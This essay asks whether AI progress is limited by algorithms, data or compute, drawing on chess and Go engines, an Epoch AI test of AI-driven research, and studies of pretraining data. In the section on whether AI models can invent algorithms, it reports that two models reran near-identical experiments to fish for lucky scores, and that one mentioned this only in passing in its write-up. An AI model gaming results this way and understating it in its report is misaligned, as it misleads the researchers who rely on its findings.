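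The figures from chess don't carry over to AI. Chess compute grew by 38% a year and AI training compute grew about fourfold a year, so even identical algorithms would produce different hardware shares in the two fields. Chess ratings also flatten near the top partly because of draws, which have no obvious equivalent in writing software or doing research.

### Can AI models invent the algorithms?

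If a lack of new algorithms were limiting AI, AI systems that could invent them would remove the limit. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI can do this by asking two models to develop a new method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper that introduced that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

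OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a method with 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% at equal training time, because it made training much slower. The method also seems to have come from existing techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Stockfish's developers guard against this kind of luck by testing in two stages and limiting repeated attempts. In Owen and Bye's test, people had to check every result by hand, which used up some of the labour the AI models were meant to save.

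Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data did better, but they still did not match the human result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that the models were limited by difficulty making a known idea work as well as by a shortage of ideas.

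The test covers one invention, and Owen and Bye note that progress has been exceptionally fast, so the result describes 2026 models and isn't a forecast. It shows that experiments requiring few resources and a numerical score aren't enough for a model to produce good research. Even if models get better at this, compute may limit them next. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company said the rise coincided with more use of its coding agent and more available compute. As with chess ratings, the two possible causes rose together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

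### Why Go programs stopped needing human games

AlphaGo learned from human games in 2015 and 2016, and a year later AlphaGo Zero learned without them. Go's rules are exact, so a program can simulate any sequence of moves without error. Playing a game takes only computation, so DeepMind could produce millions of games in days. Every game ends with a clear winner, so each one can be labeled correctly without human help.

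Self-play also gives the program an opponent that always matches its strength, so the games improve as the program does. A collection of human games stays at the level of the people who played them.

Self-play works much less well when one of these conditions fails, even in games. Braun found this when many training games stopped without a clear result.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates three kinds of data shortage, and games have had all of them:

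| Shortage | In games | In current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: too few examples of a familiar kind | Large chess networks trained on 10,000 games did badly on new positions | Limited text is already reducing the gains from larger models |
| Quality: examples that show too little skill | A Go network trained on human moves fell behind one trained by self-play | Demonstrations by experts stop at the experts' own level |
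| Coverage: no examples of some skill or situation | KataGo's games rarely included the positions that its attackers used | Code is plentiful, but records of good research judgement are scarce |

Self-play solved the shortages of quantity and quality in Go, but coverage remained a weakness even in a superhuman program.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Researchers measure software progress in language models by how much less training compute a given level of ability needs each year. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates whose central values ranged from 3 to 20 times less per year. Ho's best guess was 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. Ho's range is wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Ho also reported Parker Whitfill's criticism that one of Ho's own estimates might be up to nine times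 too fast.

Even the best guess, tenfold progress a year, is hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. The two networks do not look different enough to explain such a large gain. Ho therefore suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from the few methods that save more compute at larger budgets.

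In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to the term "algorithmic progress" because forecasters use it for whatever progress remains after they account for compute. Grace's estimate for chess had the same weakness.

Part of the measured gain may even come from compute that the measurement leaves out. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. According to Ho's review, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and used 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Stockfish benefited from Leela's training compute in the same way.

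The most direct test so far is *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Patel and Han took a typical published training method and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. The design is the same as testing old and new engines on old and new hardware, with data in place of hardware.

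Better data cut the compute needed for the same test scores by a factor of 12.0, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Independent gains would multiply to a factor of 44, but the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Either the two improvements overlap a good deal or the measurements are noisy. Patel and Han call the effects mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a method effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

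The models were very small, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han think that data quality might matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also point out that many improvements in methods made larger training runs possible, an effect their experiment could not measure. Gundlach and colleagues put the contribution of better data at no more than threefold and consider that figure highly uncertain. The evidence therefore supports a large role for data, but its share is unsettled.

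Much of the improvement in data also came from better algorithms. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had recommended, about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 2025 collection drew on much more of the web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would help a model most. Most of the collections are selections from the same web archive. Filtering lets a developer get more from a fixed stock of text, so a long run of gains from better data does not rule out that stock eventually running out.

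### Running out of human text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2024 that, if trends continued, developers would reach the point of training on roughly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. One forum user who shared Millidge's essay guessed 2028 to 2031, without showing a calculation. These are estimates of when the supply of text will stop growing fast enough to keep up with developers' use of it, and progress could continue after that.

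Patel and Han don't know whether text written by AI models can replace human text. If it can't, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall. Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing argument that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, so a fixed stock of text need not limit progress.

Forethought takes a similar view of research done by AI systems. Better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought considers data quality a more serious problem. Developers now improve it by filtering text and paying experts for demonstrations, but both methods rely on existing human skill. Above human level, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow progress but doubts that data problems would more than double the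 length of the transition.

### Tasks that a computer can check

Some work outside games also has exact rules and a clear result. In computer-verified mathematics, a person or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, so the proof either passes or fails. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used AlphaZero's learning method with this kind of checker in place of the rules of Go, practising on problems that another model had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. People supplied the problems, much as human chess players supplied varied positions for Ruoss and colleagues, but AlphaProof found the proofs itself.

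Automated tests can partly check code. AI companies now also buy practice environments for other tasks, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw these purchases as a sign of weakness, arguing that companies wouldn't need to train so many separate skills into models beforehand if the models could soon learn on the job as people do.

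Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will accelerate mainly on tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and much less on other work. They also expect AI to help most with the parts of AI research where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. A new type of network is harder to check because its value may appear only in a large and expensive training run.

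Open-ended work, such as advising a client or choosing a research direction, often produces no quick and reliable result for an AI system to learn from. A developer can ask people or another AI model to grade the work, but then the system learns what the grader rewards.

Forethought argues that this limit is temporary because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method learned both. However, chess, shogi and Go all have exact rules, easy simulation and a clear result, so AlphaZero is weak evidence that methods transfer to tasks without those features. Even between games, one of KataGo's improvements gave no benefit when Braun tried it in chess. Forethought has better support in its other examples, such as transformers, which researchers developed for text and later used for images and robots. Transformers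 still needed suitable training data in each new field.

### Telling a data limit from an algorithm limit

A slowdown in AI progress would not by itself show which input caused it. The grid that Patel and Han used could do so if someone repeated it at several much larger budgets. At each budget, the experimenter would hold training compute fixed and measure what new data adds to the current method and what a new method adds to the current data:

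| Binding factor | New data, current method | Current data, new method | More compute, current data and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Algorithms | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain |
| Compute | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |

The new data would have to be new human work, or machine-made examples with the compute used to produce them counted. Otherwise, gains from distillation would be credited to data when they came from another model's training compute. The experimenter would also have to adjust the size of the network for each combination, because a network can be too small to use extra data or so large that it may memorise the data it has.

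Companies could provide cheaper evidence from their accounts. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its elasticity. If the share of spending on data rose for several years, that would suggest the company considered data increasingly scarce. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on this spending. They also propose asking research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The same survey could ask about twice the data.

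Outsiders can more easily observe the pattern of progress across tasks. If training compute keeps growing and models keep improving at formal proofs and tested code but stall at work that is hard to check, that would point to a shortage of reliable examples and feedback, because the same networks and training methods would still be working where feedback was plentiful. A stall in both kinds of work, despite more compute and new checkable problems, would point to algorithms. A stall just after compute growth slowed would fit neither explanation well, because gains from methods that save more compute at larger scales would slow too.
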